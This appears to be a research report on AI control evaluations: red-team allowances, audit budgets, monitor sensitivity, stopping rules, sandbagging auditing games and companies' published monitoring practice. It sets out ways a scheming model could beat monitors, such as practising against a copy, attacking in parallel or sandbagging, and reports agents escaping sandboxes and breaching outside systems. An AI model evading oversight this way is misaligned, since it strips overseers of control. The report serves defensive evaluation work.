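These models usually assume that the auditor knows what the adversary wants, but the company in the two-target example can limit its expected loss without knowing this. Auditing the targets with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 limits that loss to 0.75 whichever target the opponent attacks. The company does need to know how much it would lose from an attack on each target. If an attack on the second target would cause a loss of 3 rather than 1, the same policy allows an expected loss of 2.25, whereas an equal split would have limited it to 1.5.

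Deterrence is much more sensitive to mistakes about the opponent. Suppose a company believes that its agent would gain 1 from an undetected attack and lose 4 if caught. Detecting more than 20% of attacks would then deter the agent, so the company settles for a detection rate of 25%. If the agent would lose only 2, the threshold is actually 33%, so the agent attacks at every opportunity and 75% of its attacks get through. The company would be safer dividing its audits according to its own losses and treating any deterrence as a bonus.

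Das and colleagues give a method for learning an audit policy from experience when the auditor doesn't know how many people are tempted to lie, even if the number changes from round to round. The guaranteed limit on its average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy is a tenth as large after 100 times as many rounds. But the auditor needs to know the payments and penalties, and has to see how well each round turned out. A company may never find out about a successful attack, so it could mistake a bad policy for a good one. The method also assumes that every audit reveals the truth, and Das and colleagues leave inaccurate audits to future work.

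Yan and colleagues assume that auditors know how many alerts honest work usually produces, and that attackers can't realistically distort those numbers. These assumptions are less safe when an untrusted agent does most of the work, because the agent's own output helps determine what looks normal. A company can reduce the problem by basing its cut-offs on work by people or a model it trusts.

A cautious evaluator assumes that the opponent knows the audit policy when predicting where it will attack, much as they would tell a red team the rules. The assumption matters most when audits are badly divided. If the company always audits the first target, an opponent that doesn't know this will probably attack it and fail, while one that does will attack the second and succeed. If the company uses the best split, knowing the probabilities doesn't help the opponent, because both targets offer it the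 same expected gain.

The same assumption may be too generous to the company when the question is whether the opponent will attack at all. A detection rate of 50% can't deter a model that believes the rate is 5%, unless the model would lose more than 19 times as much if caught as it would gain if not. Von Stengel finds that an inspector who can announce and commit to a random schedule does better than one who cannot, because the other side then behaves legally for as long as inspections remain. A company that wants to deter its agents may therefore do better to disclose its overall audit rates, while keeping secret which changes it will audit and how many audits it has left.

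## What is the red team given, and how does each allowance change the result?

Testers decide what the red team knows about the audit policy, which models and data it may use, how much it may practise, how many attempts it gets, how much time and staff it has, and which model carries out the attacks. More generous allowances usually raise the measured rate at which attacks succeed undetected, and the table shows when they make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

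| Affordance | A generous setting | What it represents | When it makes the safeguards look too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the safeguards | A full description of the monitor, the audit rule and the response to an attack | A model that learned about the safeguards in training or worked them out | The company has kept these details from the model |
| Access to models and data | A copy of the monitor and samples of ordinary work | A model that does this work every day and can predict the monitor's scores | The model has no way to run the monitor |
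| Practice before the test | Trial attacks that don't count | Planning skill that the red team lacks | The model would have to succeed without feedback |
| Number of attempts | Many, with no penalty for being caught | A long deployment, or many copies of one model | The company withdraws the agent at the first discovery |
| Time and staff | Months of work by specialists | The reasoning of a more capable model | Rarely, because most red teams have too little of both |
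| Ability of the attacking model | A model trained to attack well | A schemer that uses all its ability | The training taught it skills it would otherwise lack |

### Why testers are generous

In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2024 control protocols, explains why he favours the red team. One reason is that a real schemer might well have the same advantages. A model could learn about its safeguards from papers in its training data, from being taught about the company to make it more useful, or from noticing the safeguards' effects. Shlegeris also thinks that a clever person who knows game theory could often take less than an hour to find a near-optimal strategy against the safeguards he expects, so a capable model might find one too.

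Another reason is that safeguards that work against a well-informed attacker should also work against an ill-informed one, so the company doesn't have to prove that its model is ignorant. Testers can measure how well a model carries out a plan they give it, but it is much harder to measure whether the model could have thought of the plan, because training it on similar problems may teach it the few insights it needs.

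Generous red-team allowances also make it harder to argue badly for a model's safety. If developers could claim that their models are too uninformed or too poorly coordinated to attack, they might run several weak experiments and report the ones that happened to suggest safety. Regulators could more easily enforce a single procedure with worst-case assumptions about everything that is hard to measure.

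Shlegeris acknowledges that a company that judges safeguards only against a fully informed and perfectly coordinated attacker will undervalue cheap ones that work well against weaker attackers. The assumed attacker can also be implausible. In one earlier study, researchers needed specialised computer hardware to calculate the attacker's best rate of attack, and Shlegeris considers it absurd that a model could solve the same problem unaided. He suggests that about half of control research should make these conservative assumptions. He had become less enthusiastic about them over the previous year, mainly because he no longer thought companies were likely to produce clear safety cases against catastrophic risk.

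He also does not make every assumption a cautious one. "We have to be non-conservative somewhere in our planning," he writes, since otherwise there would be nothing to plan. For almost any task, some harmful change would probably get past the safeguards. If testers counted the existence of such a change as a failure, every set of safeguards would score zero, so they measure how often the attacking model produces one.

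The red team may plan the attack by studying typical tasks, practising against the monitor and calculating when to attack, but it may not see the tasks used in the test. The attacking model has to adapt the plan to each of those tasks by itself. The result therefore depends on the model's ability, and if testers underestimate that ability, the result will be too optimistic however much the red team knows.

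### A design the attacker knows

Shlegeris compares these assumptions to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled a former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre telling him that people there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

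One weakness in the analogy, as Shlegeris points out, is that a company may have much more control over what its AI learns than the United States had over what the Kremlin learned. The company could, for example, remove descriptions of its safeguards from the training data.

A cipher also keeps its secret in a key that is easy to replace, so a good cipher loses almost no security when its design leaks. Random audits are similar, because the company can publish the audit rate and still keep secret which pieces of work it will check. A monitor has no such key and is hard to replace. It could lose much of its detection rate if it leaks, because anyone with a copy can test how it would score a piece of work before submitting it.

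A monitor that does badly against a fully informed red team may still be useful if the model being monitored doesn't know what the safeguards are. A developer can measure how much it relies on this secrecy by running the test twice, giving the red team a description of the safeguards only once. If the monitor detects 64% of attacks by the uninformed red team and 45% by the informed one, 19 percentage points of detection depend on secrecy, and the developer can count on them only to the extent that it can keep the safeguards secret from the model.

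### Access and practice

Letting the red team practice against the monitor can lower the detection rate as much as a large cut in the audit budget. If practice reduced the monitor's d′ from 2 to 1, the detection rate at a 5% budget would fall from 64% to 26%. Without practice, the rate would fall that far only if the company cut its budget to about 0.4%.

When a red team picks the plan that did best in practice, that plan's practice score is likely to be too high. Suppose the team tries 20 plans on 50 tasks each, and every plan has a true success rate of 20%. By luck, the best one will appear to succeed about 30% of the time. Reporting that figure would overstate the risk by half, so testers should measure the chosen plan on new tasks. Shlegeris also worries about red teams that use automated searches to find weaknesses and then teach those weaknesses to the attacking model, which might make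 the model far more capable than testers should expect.

The result also depends on when the red team gets access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that a model tested before release may not yet have all its protections, such as the systems that detect and respond to abuse. An early test can therefore overstate what an attacker would achieve, though it gives the company time to fix what the red team finds. Testing after release covers the complete safeguards, but users already have the model by then.

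Testers can also weaken the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests loosening thresholds, instead of giving the red team extra knowledge, when a real attacker might put in more effort than the red team. With a d′ of 2, reducing the audit budget from 5% to 1% would lower the detection rate from 64% to 37%. Nobody knows how many extra months of an attacker's work that drop is equivalent to, so testers can't tell whether they have compensated too little or too much.

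### Attempts and the stopping rule

As the first worked example showed, repeated attacks are much less dangerous if the company withdraws the agent at the first discovery. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of undetected success, a 10% chance of being caught and an 85% chance of failing unnoticed. If being caught has no consequences, the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds undetected is

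1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

If being caught ends the contest, the attacker has to succeed before auditors catch it. Attacks that fail unnoticed only postpone the outcome. With s as the chance of undetected success in one attempt and c as the chance of being caught, the attacker's chance with unlimited attempts is

s / (s + c) = 5 / (5 + 10) = 33%

An attacker with unlimited attempts under this rule does worse than one with ten free attempts. If the attacker has only n attempts, its chance is smaller, because the contest may run out before either outcome occurs:

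P(undetected success within n attempts) = s / (s + c) × (1 − (1 − s − c)^n)

| Attempts | Being caught has no consequences | Being caught ends the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 33% |

When being caught ends the contest, the ratio of s to c matters more than s alone. Compare the attacker above with a more careful one that succeeds on 1% of attempts and is caught on 0.5%. The careful attacker is a fifth as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but its chance of success with unlimited attempts is 67%, twice the other attacker's. A red team told to maximise its success rate per attempt would reject the careful plan. Testers should therefore tell the red team which stopping rule applies and score it on the whole contest.

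The stopping rule protects the company only if the company can act in time. If ten copies of a model attack at once, or the agent makes ten attacks before the first audit result arrives, the chance of at least one undetected success returns to 40%.

These figures assume that attempts are independent. If the attacker can exploit a weakness in the safeguards either every time or never, ten attempts may be no better than one, leaving its chance of success at 5%. If the attacker learns from its failures, its chance is higher. For example, if its success rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, ten free attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

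*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers people who try to get dangerous help from an AI assistant and can open a new account after a ban. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers, because bans would waste their time and make the results more erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban.

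If each attempt in the earlier example takes an hour, an attacker that faces no bans needs 20 hours on average to succeed. If getting back in after each ban takes 40 hours, it needs 100 hours on average, because it can expect two bans before succeeding. Counting the time lost to bans is a sensible way to score human users, but it would be too generous to an attacking agent that the company would withdraw permanently.

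Feedback is a separate allowance. Clymer and colleagues describe three versions of their test:

- Red-teamers don't know what a correct answer contains and lose a lot of time for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic version and the least cautious.
- They don't know the answer but can submit without penalty, for example once every five minutes. Clymer and colleagues choose this version.
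- They know the answer in advance and only have to get the assistant to produce it. This is the most cautious version and the least realistic.

A short test can also let a red team gain too much from one discovery. In the same example, the developer repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours. A red-teamer who finds one could use it on every request in the test before the next repair, whereas a real user would need only a few answers in that time. Clymer and colleagues therefore start a repair after 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first.

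### What auditing games show about access

The best evidence that access changes results comes from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and investigators try to discover it. The investigators are defenders, but like a red team, they have limited time to find something that may be well hidden, and they can fail because it isn't there or because they didn't look in the right place.

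Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). They drew on an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), but let the red team add harmless models designed to look suspicious. The final game had five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were harmless. The team of three or four investigators had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with permission.

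| Model | Truth | Investigators' belief that it was sandbagging, without training | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got two or three right. In the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model a company should deploy. In the second, training access allowed them to correct their views of Cedar and Maple, but they got Oak wrong after classifying it correctly the first time.

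With one team and five models, the improvement from one correct answer to two could easily be luck, and the second phase added time as well as access. The result for Cedar is more convincing because training it on a single correct example sharply raised its scores, revealing the ability it had been hiding.

Lack of time probably hurt the investigators' results as much as lack of access did. They never trained Yew, and they didn't train any model on the one type of task where Oak was sandbagging. Analysis after the game suggests that each step would probably have led to a right answer, bringing the total to four out of five. But the researchers knew the answers by then, and they caution that success with hindsight is not strong evidence that the team could have won.

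*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models. Each model had been trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

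With only ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to produce varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Other tools lowered success below the chat-only rate, to 30.9% when the investigator could read the results of an earlier automated audit and to 22.3% with a tool meant to make the model's answers more honest by altering its internal workings.

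Access to a model's internals helped only in some cases. Tools for inspecting them raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, success stayed at about 34%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. In a control evaluation, a list of allowances can therefore make the red team seem stronger than it was. Testers should also record which allowances the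 red team used and whether its results improved.

### Official rules on testers' resources

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for the most capable general-purpose models, specifies in unusual detail what testers should get. It applies to companies that sign it and covers both their own testers and independent outside ones. A company doesn't need outside testing if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it has searched for qualified testers and found none.

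| Resource | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activations, raw outputs and chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures |
| Information | As appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most |
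| Staff | Adequate numbers, with expertise such as a PhD, a published test method or three years' relevant work |
| Computing and engineering | Enough for long runs, repeat runs and fixing faults that would make the model look less capable |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for testers. At the lowest level, testers can only send the model requests and read its outputs, and they get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings and get substantial information. At the highest level, they have full access, including permission to train the model. The paper suggests the lowest level for a minor update and the highest for a model with a large jump in capability.

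According to Charnock and colleagues, limited access can make testers miss dangerous abilities, and more time and information can also keep testers from overestimating a model. For the company, the main drawbacks of giving more access are the risk of leaks and the demands on its staff. Testers have sometimes had much less than the Code's 20 days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

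The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* focuses on what developers should document. They should state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering, and what they assume. They should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence with help from third parties, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The institute's summary of these steps gives no minimum number of people or hours. A developer could therefore follow them with a small red team, but readers could still compare that team with the attackers the developer named.

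Neither document fits scheming well. The EU Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, but when the model itself is the attacker, there is no such person to match. The Code's glossary describes an outside group of hackers as having about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. It counts a hostile AI model among "insider threats", but defines these without figures for skill, time or money.

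### How a generous test can still be too easy

A red team given every other advantage may still be a weak attacker if it has too little time. Suppose four testers work eight-hour days for 20 business days, or 640 hours in total, and find no way past the safeguards. If they were equally likely to find one in any hour, they can be 95% confident that finding one takes more than about 210 hours of work on average. The group in the EU Code's glossary would have 4,800 hours if it worked for three months of 20 days each. At one discovery every 210 hours, it would find more than 20 ways past the safeguards.

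The red team would have to search for about 280,000 hours, or 140 working years, without success to be 95% confident that this group had no more than a 5% chance of finding anything. No company can match a determined attacker's effort by hiring more people, which is a good argument for giving the red team extra knowledge. But even a full description of the safeguards won't compensate if none of the four ever thinks of a certain kind of attack.

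Red-team members may also not try their hardest. Clymer and colleagues warn that they may get bored, or may work for the developer and own shares in it, which gives them a reason not to delay a release. In their example, the red team is made up of contractors who own no shares and earn a bonus for results, and those who do much worse than the others are dropped. A public competition is also held to attract people with different ideas. Google DeepMind recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, because otherwise both may overlook the same weaknesses.

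Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be more competent on average than the attackers they represent. A red team can meet this requirement in their example, where the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, but may not be able to when the attacker is a model that programs better than anyone on the team.

Testers usually have the untrusted model produce the attacks, but they may not get its strongest ones. In the first worked example, 20 of the red team's 200 harmful changes went undetected but failed to work. If better preparation had made those changes work, the rate of undetected success would have been 30% instead of 20%, with the same monitor and the same detection rate.

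A scheming model might attack badly on purpose to make the safeguards look good. Taylor and colleagues found that prompting couldn't reliably bring out hidden abilities, but training on one correct example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. They had deliberately trained the models to sandbag, and they caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove. Shlegeris recommends training the model on the task when it might be hiding what it can do. He warns that too much training could teach it new skills, so testers need a wide range of tasks and should keep the training tasks separate from the test.

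Testers can look for signs of a weak red team by recording its progress over time. Clymer and colleagues plot how many harmful requests each red-teamer has fulfilled against the hours spent, and extend the trend. If the number is still rising when time runs out, the final figure is a minimum. A flat line is more reassuring, but it may only mean the red team has run out of ideas.

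## How do test budgets compare with the checking AI companies do?

Control evaluations often let people audit 1% to 5% of an agent's work. OpenAI's published figures imply that its staff reviewed at most 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs after an alert. Even a small test budget can therefore cover a hundred or more times the share of work that people review in practice, although companies also have protections that many tests leave out.

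Few companies publish enough for a comparison. When the research organisation GovAI wrote *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, it knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had released any information about offline monitoring, which checks an agent's work after it has acted. Most of the published figures cover agents that the companies use internally.

### One run in 10,000

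In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its own coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, the company monitored tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to its safety and security staff for review. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious problems such as coherent scheming.

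If each conversation was one run, "tens of millions" means at least ten million runs, so people reviewed at most one in 10,000. If the total was 50 million, they reviewed one in 50,000. With an audit budget of 1%, auditors would have received at least 100,000 of these runs, and with a budget of 5%, at least 500,000.

The two kinds of percentage don't measure quite the same thing. An audit budget is a limit that testers set in advance, and they usually assume that auditors use all of it. OpenAI's figure is the number of alerts that crossed a threshold, and its staff may have had time to review more. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. If half of them did, ordinary work produced only about 500 alerts, or at most one for every 20,000 runs. Testers usually define the budget as the share of honest work that is flagged, and OpenAI's share was lower still because some of those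 500 alerts would have been real misbehaviour.

The number of reviews is less unusual than the share reviewed. A thousand reviews in five months is about 46 a week. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 50 runs a week sent to researchers for manual review, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The software company described earlier would also do 50 audits a week if it checked 5% of its 1,000 changes. At 15 minutes per review, any of these workloads would take one person about a day and a half.

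A 5% budget is therefore realistic for a small firm. For a company whose agents complete hundreds of thousands of runs a week, it would require thousands of hours of auditing a week, as the earlier calculation of audit costs showed. To make do with 50 reviews, such a company needs a much better monitor. The formula for bell-curve scores shows how much better:

| Share of honest work flagged | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 4 |
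|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% of attacks flagged | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 24% | 61% |

At a budget of 0.01%, a monitor needs a d′ of about 4.1 to flag 64% of attacks, the share that a monitor with a d′ of 2 flags at 5%. Both companies run further automated checks between the first flag and the human reader, so the relevant d′ is for the whole sequence, which may be higher than any single monitor's. But the formula is least reliable at small budgets, as explained earlier. To measure the detection rate directly at 0.01%, testers would need 100,000 honest tasks to get even ten above the cut-off.

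These counts also leave out ordinary code review. Anthropic lists pull request reviews among the controls that can block an agent's work, separately from its offline monitoring. These reviews may be much less thorough than audits, but a test that allows only audits doesn't include them.

### How much the monitors read

In a typical control evaluation, a monitor scores everything before anyone audits a suspicious run. OpenAI comes close to this for its internal coding agents. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared AI companies' public disclosures and put OpenAI's coverage at about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*.

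Business Today reported that by October 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs of its frontier models. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) For some other activity, OpenAI uses a random sample. Of the activity that passes a first automated check, 5% still gets further review, according to NDTV Profit's report on a post OpenAI published on 29 October.

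This 5% sample resembles a familiar audit budget, except that an AI model reviews it and a person sees a case only if later checks also find it suspicious. The sample can catch at most one in 20 of the attacks that the first check misses, so it is more useful for estimating how many were missed. If further review finds three real problems in the sample, about 60 have probably passed the first check, although with so few found, the true number could be from about 12 to 175.

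Anthropic's coverage varied more in the period covered by its August report, which ran from February to July. The commentary on the report gives a different sampling rate for each type of internal traffic: 100%, 25%, 5%, 0.2% and 0.02%. A sampling rate multiplies the detection rate, because a monitor can't flag what it doesn't read:

share of attacks flagged = share of work sampled × share of sampled attacks flagged

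If a monitor flags 64% of the attacks it reads, it flags 16% of all attacks when it reads a quarter of the work, and about one in 800 when it reads 0.2%. These figures apply to single-act attacks. A longer attack gives the company more chances to sample part of it.

A monitor can also check more text than its sampling rate suggests. The commentary reports that roughly half of the text from common coding agents reached Anthropic's more thorough monitor at some point, even though that monitor's highest sampling rate was 25%. This is probably because each sample includes earlier parts of the same conversation. Testers who want to match a company's coverage therefore need to know whether its percentage refers to actions, runs or text.

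If monitoring coverage is low, a company may be unable to work out what happened in an incident. In one case in the Risk Report, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion and believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, so the August rates no longer describe its coverage.

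Customers' use of the models gets less human attention. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some outside deployments of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers. Business customers can send the alerts to their own security teams instead. The audit budget for these deployments therefore depends on the customer, and could be zero if nobody reads the alerts.

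### An audit budget has no clock

Suppose two companies each audit 5% of their agents' work and flag 64% of attacks. One audits all flagged changes before they take effect, and the other audits them two weeks later. A control evaluation that counts an attack as caught when it reaches an auditor gives both companies the same score, although the second may discover an attack only after the damage is done.

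If auditors recognise every attack they check, the share that a company stops in time is

share stopped in time = P(flagged) × P(review ends before the harm | flagged)

Suppose a third of attacks do their harm after five minutes, a third after two hours and a third after a week, and the monitor is equally likely to flag each kind. The company's results then depend heavily on the delay:

| When review ends | Share of attacks flagged | Share stopped in time |
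|---|---|---|
| Before the action takes effect | 64% | 64% |
| 30 minutes later | 64% | 43% |
| One day later | 64% | 21% |
| Two weeks later | 64% | 0% |

Late review still helps if the company can undo the damage. The company can remove a hidden flaw from its code before anyone exploits it, but it can't recover a secret that the agent has already sent to an outsider. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in its Risk Report. A control evaluation could likewise count late detection as a success only for attacks that the company can reverse.

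A delay also gives the agent time for more attacks before anyone can withdraw it. An agent that attacks once every three minutes could make the ten attacks in the earlier example during a 30-minute delay.

Both companies monitor their internal coding agents after the session ends, according to Help Net Security. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers put the delay at OpenAI at about 30 minutes, and point out that a risk score can arrive after someone has reviewed a pull request or merged it into the company's code. In a typical control evaluation, by contrast, the auditor sees a suspicious change first and can reject it. OpenAI acknowledged in March that shorter delays would make its system more useful for security and might eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

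OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its internal coding agents and frontier training runs at least every 30 minutes. When its paging system is on, high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. If an attack begins just after a check, staff may not hear of it for about 45 minutes, and then need time to read the evidence and contain the problem. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically, which removes part of this delay.

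Anthropic's figure of about 50 runs a week measures how much people review, not how long each case waits. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis gives a lower figure, roughly 30 summaries a week, so the number reviewed may have risen, but the waiting time could have stayed the same or grown.

An audit budget that fixes only the average share of work also doesn't account for the worst delays. If alerts arrive evenly, one person can easily deal with 50 a week. If 200 arrive at once because many copies of an agent misbehave together, the last one waits for 50 hours of work, which is more than a week for one person. The reviewer may sort the alerts by urgency, but an attack near the bottom of the list will still have more time to succeed.

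### What two incidents show about delay

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that lasted several days, so time mattered as much as the number of runs checked.

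OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its strengthened monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop the agents before they reached outside services.

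Whether the alert came in time depends on what counts as harm. It came half an hour after the escape from the sandbox, but more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. With the same monitor, sensitivity and audit budget, a control evaluation would count the replay as a success if it defined harm as an attack on another company, but as a failure if it defined harm as any escape.

The people who strengthened the system before the replay already knew how the incident had unfolded, and the recorded agents couldn't react to the new safeguards. The replay also couldn't show how responders would have handled the alert alongside their other work that day. Even if the incident had been drawn at random from all possible incidents, one success in one trial would be statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%.

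A second case is better evidence of speed because the checking happened during the training run. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen containment.

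The September response was fast, but the model had already reached the internet. The case also can't show how often the system works, because OpenAI can report only the incidents it knows about. To estimate how often alerts come in time, the company would need to run test attacks that its responders didn't expect and record when each attack began, when a person responded and when the harm would have occurred.

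### How much outsiders can conclude

Coverage and review counts measure effort, so they can't show how many attacks the companies would catch. OpenAI found that its monitor flagged everything employees reported separately, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attack records, but not how often those records reach a human reviewer. A control evaluation needs the second rate, because an attack that never reaches a person isn't audited.

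GovAI asks companies to report the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of test attacks that reach human review. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers propose publishing summary figures and giving the full operating data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. Their comparison relies on public descriptions of how the companies' systems are supposed to work, so it can't establish how well the systems work in practice.

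METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed part of Anthropic's case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the Risk Report, and call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

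Overall risk can be low even if the safeguards might not stop a hostile model. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 1%, that it would lead to catastrophe without safeguards, and that the safeguards have a 60% chance of preventing this. The risk is then 0.4%, compared with 1% without safeguards, so most of the reassurance comes from the belief that the model isn't hostile. A control evaluation tests only the safeguards, without relying on that belief.

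METR was less reassuring about companies' internal agents earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, it considered it plausible that the agents were capable of launching a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing or agreeing, and that they had both a reason and a chance to do so. Both companies have since expanded their monitoring, so this judgement may not apply to their current safeguards.

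### Stricter and looser than practice

A test setting is stricter than practice if it gives the safeguards less help than the company does, and looser if it gives them more. Common settings compare with the published figures as follows:

| Setting | Common choice in tests | Published practice | The test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checking after a flag | 1% to 5% of the work | At most 0.01% of runs at OpenAI, about 50 runs a week at Anthropic | Looser for large companies |
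| Work the monitor reads | All of it | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic at OpenAI in early 2026, 0.02% to 100% by type at Anthropic up to July | About right for OpenAI's coding agents, looser for much of Anthropic's traffic in that period |
| Timing of the audit | Before the harm | Usually after the agent has acted | Looser |
| Strength of the monitor | Weaker than the agent | A frontier reasoning model at OpenAI | Stricter, unless the monitor colludes |
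| Other protections | Often none | Code review, and automatic pauses for some alerts | Stricter |

How well a test budget matches real checking depends on the company's size. If a company makes 1,000 changes a week and its staff can audit 50 of them, a 5% budget matches what the company can check. For a large AI company, testers could set the budget by dividing the number of cases staff can review in a week by the expected volume of work. They could also set a deadline for each type of attack and count an attack as caught only if the company would have responded before the deadline.

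## Do cautious assumptions add up to a cautious result?

Cautious assumptions do not necessarily add up to a cautious result. A control evaluation usually combines assumptions that favour the attacker with others that favour the safeguards, so its result can be wrong in either direction. If every assumption favours the attacker, the result may be too pessimistic to help a company choose between safeguards.

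### Which way each assumption errs

The table sorts common assumptions by whether they overstate or understate what a real attacker would achieve.

| Assumption | Effect on the attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small audit budget | Depends | Overstates it if the company can audit more, understates it if the volume of work leaves people able to check only a tiny share |
| Perfect audits | Understates | Real auditors miss some of the attacks they check |
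| Monitor weaker than the agent | Depends | Overstates it if the company can safely use a stronger monitor, understates it if the agent improves after the test and the monitor doesn't |
| Attacker knows the rules | Usually overstates | A real model may know less |
| Constant attacking | Depends | Overstates how often attacks happen, but a model that waits for its best chances may succeed in more of the attacks it makes |
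| Today's red-team skill | Understates | A later model may find attacks that the red team missed |
| Narrow set of test tasks | Depends, but often understates | The model may attack work that the test left out, although testers may also have picked tasks that are unusually easy to sabotage |

Only the assumption that the attacker knows the rules is cautious in nearly every case.

### Why opposite errors may not cancel

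Suppose a company will audit 5% of its agent's changes, and its auditors recognise 75% of the attacks they check. To be cautious, the testers allow a budget of only 1%, but they count every audit as perfect. The first choice makes the safeguards look worse and the second makes them look better. Which effect is larger depends on the monitor:

| Monitor's sensitivity | Detection rate in the test | Detection rate in deployment | The test makes the safeguards look |
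|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 9% | 19% | Worse |
| d′ = 2 | 37% | 48% | Worse |
| d′ = 3 | 75% | 68% | Better |

The two errors cancel only when d′ is about 2.7. If the company improves its monitor from a d′ of 2 to 3, the test goes from 11 percentage points too pessimistic to 7 points too optimistic, although the testers haven't changed any of their assumptions. A good monitor flags most attacks even with a 1% budget, so the company's larger budget lets it flag few more, while its auditors still miss a quarter of the attacks that reach them.

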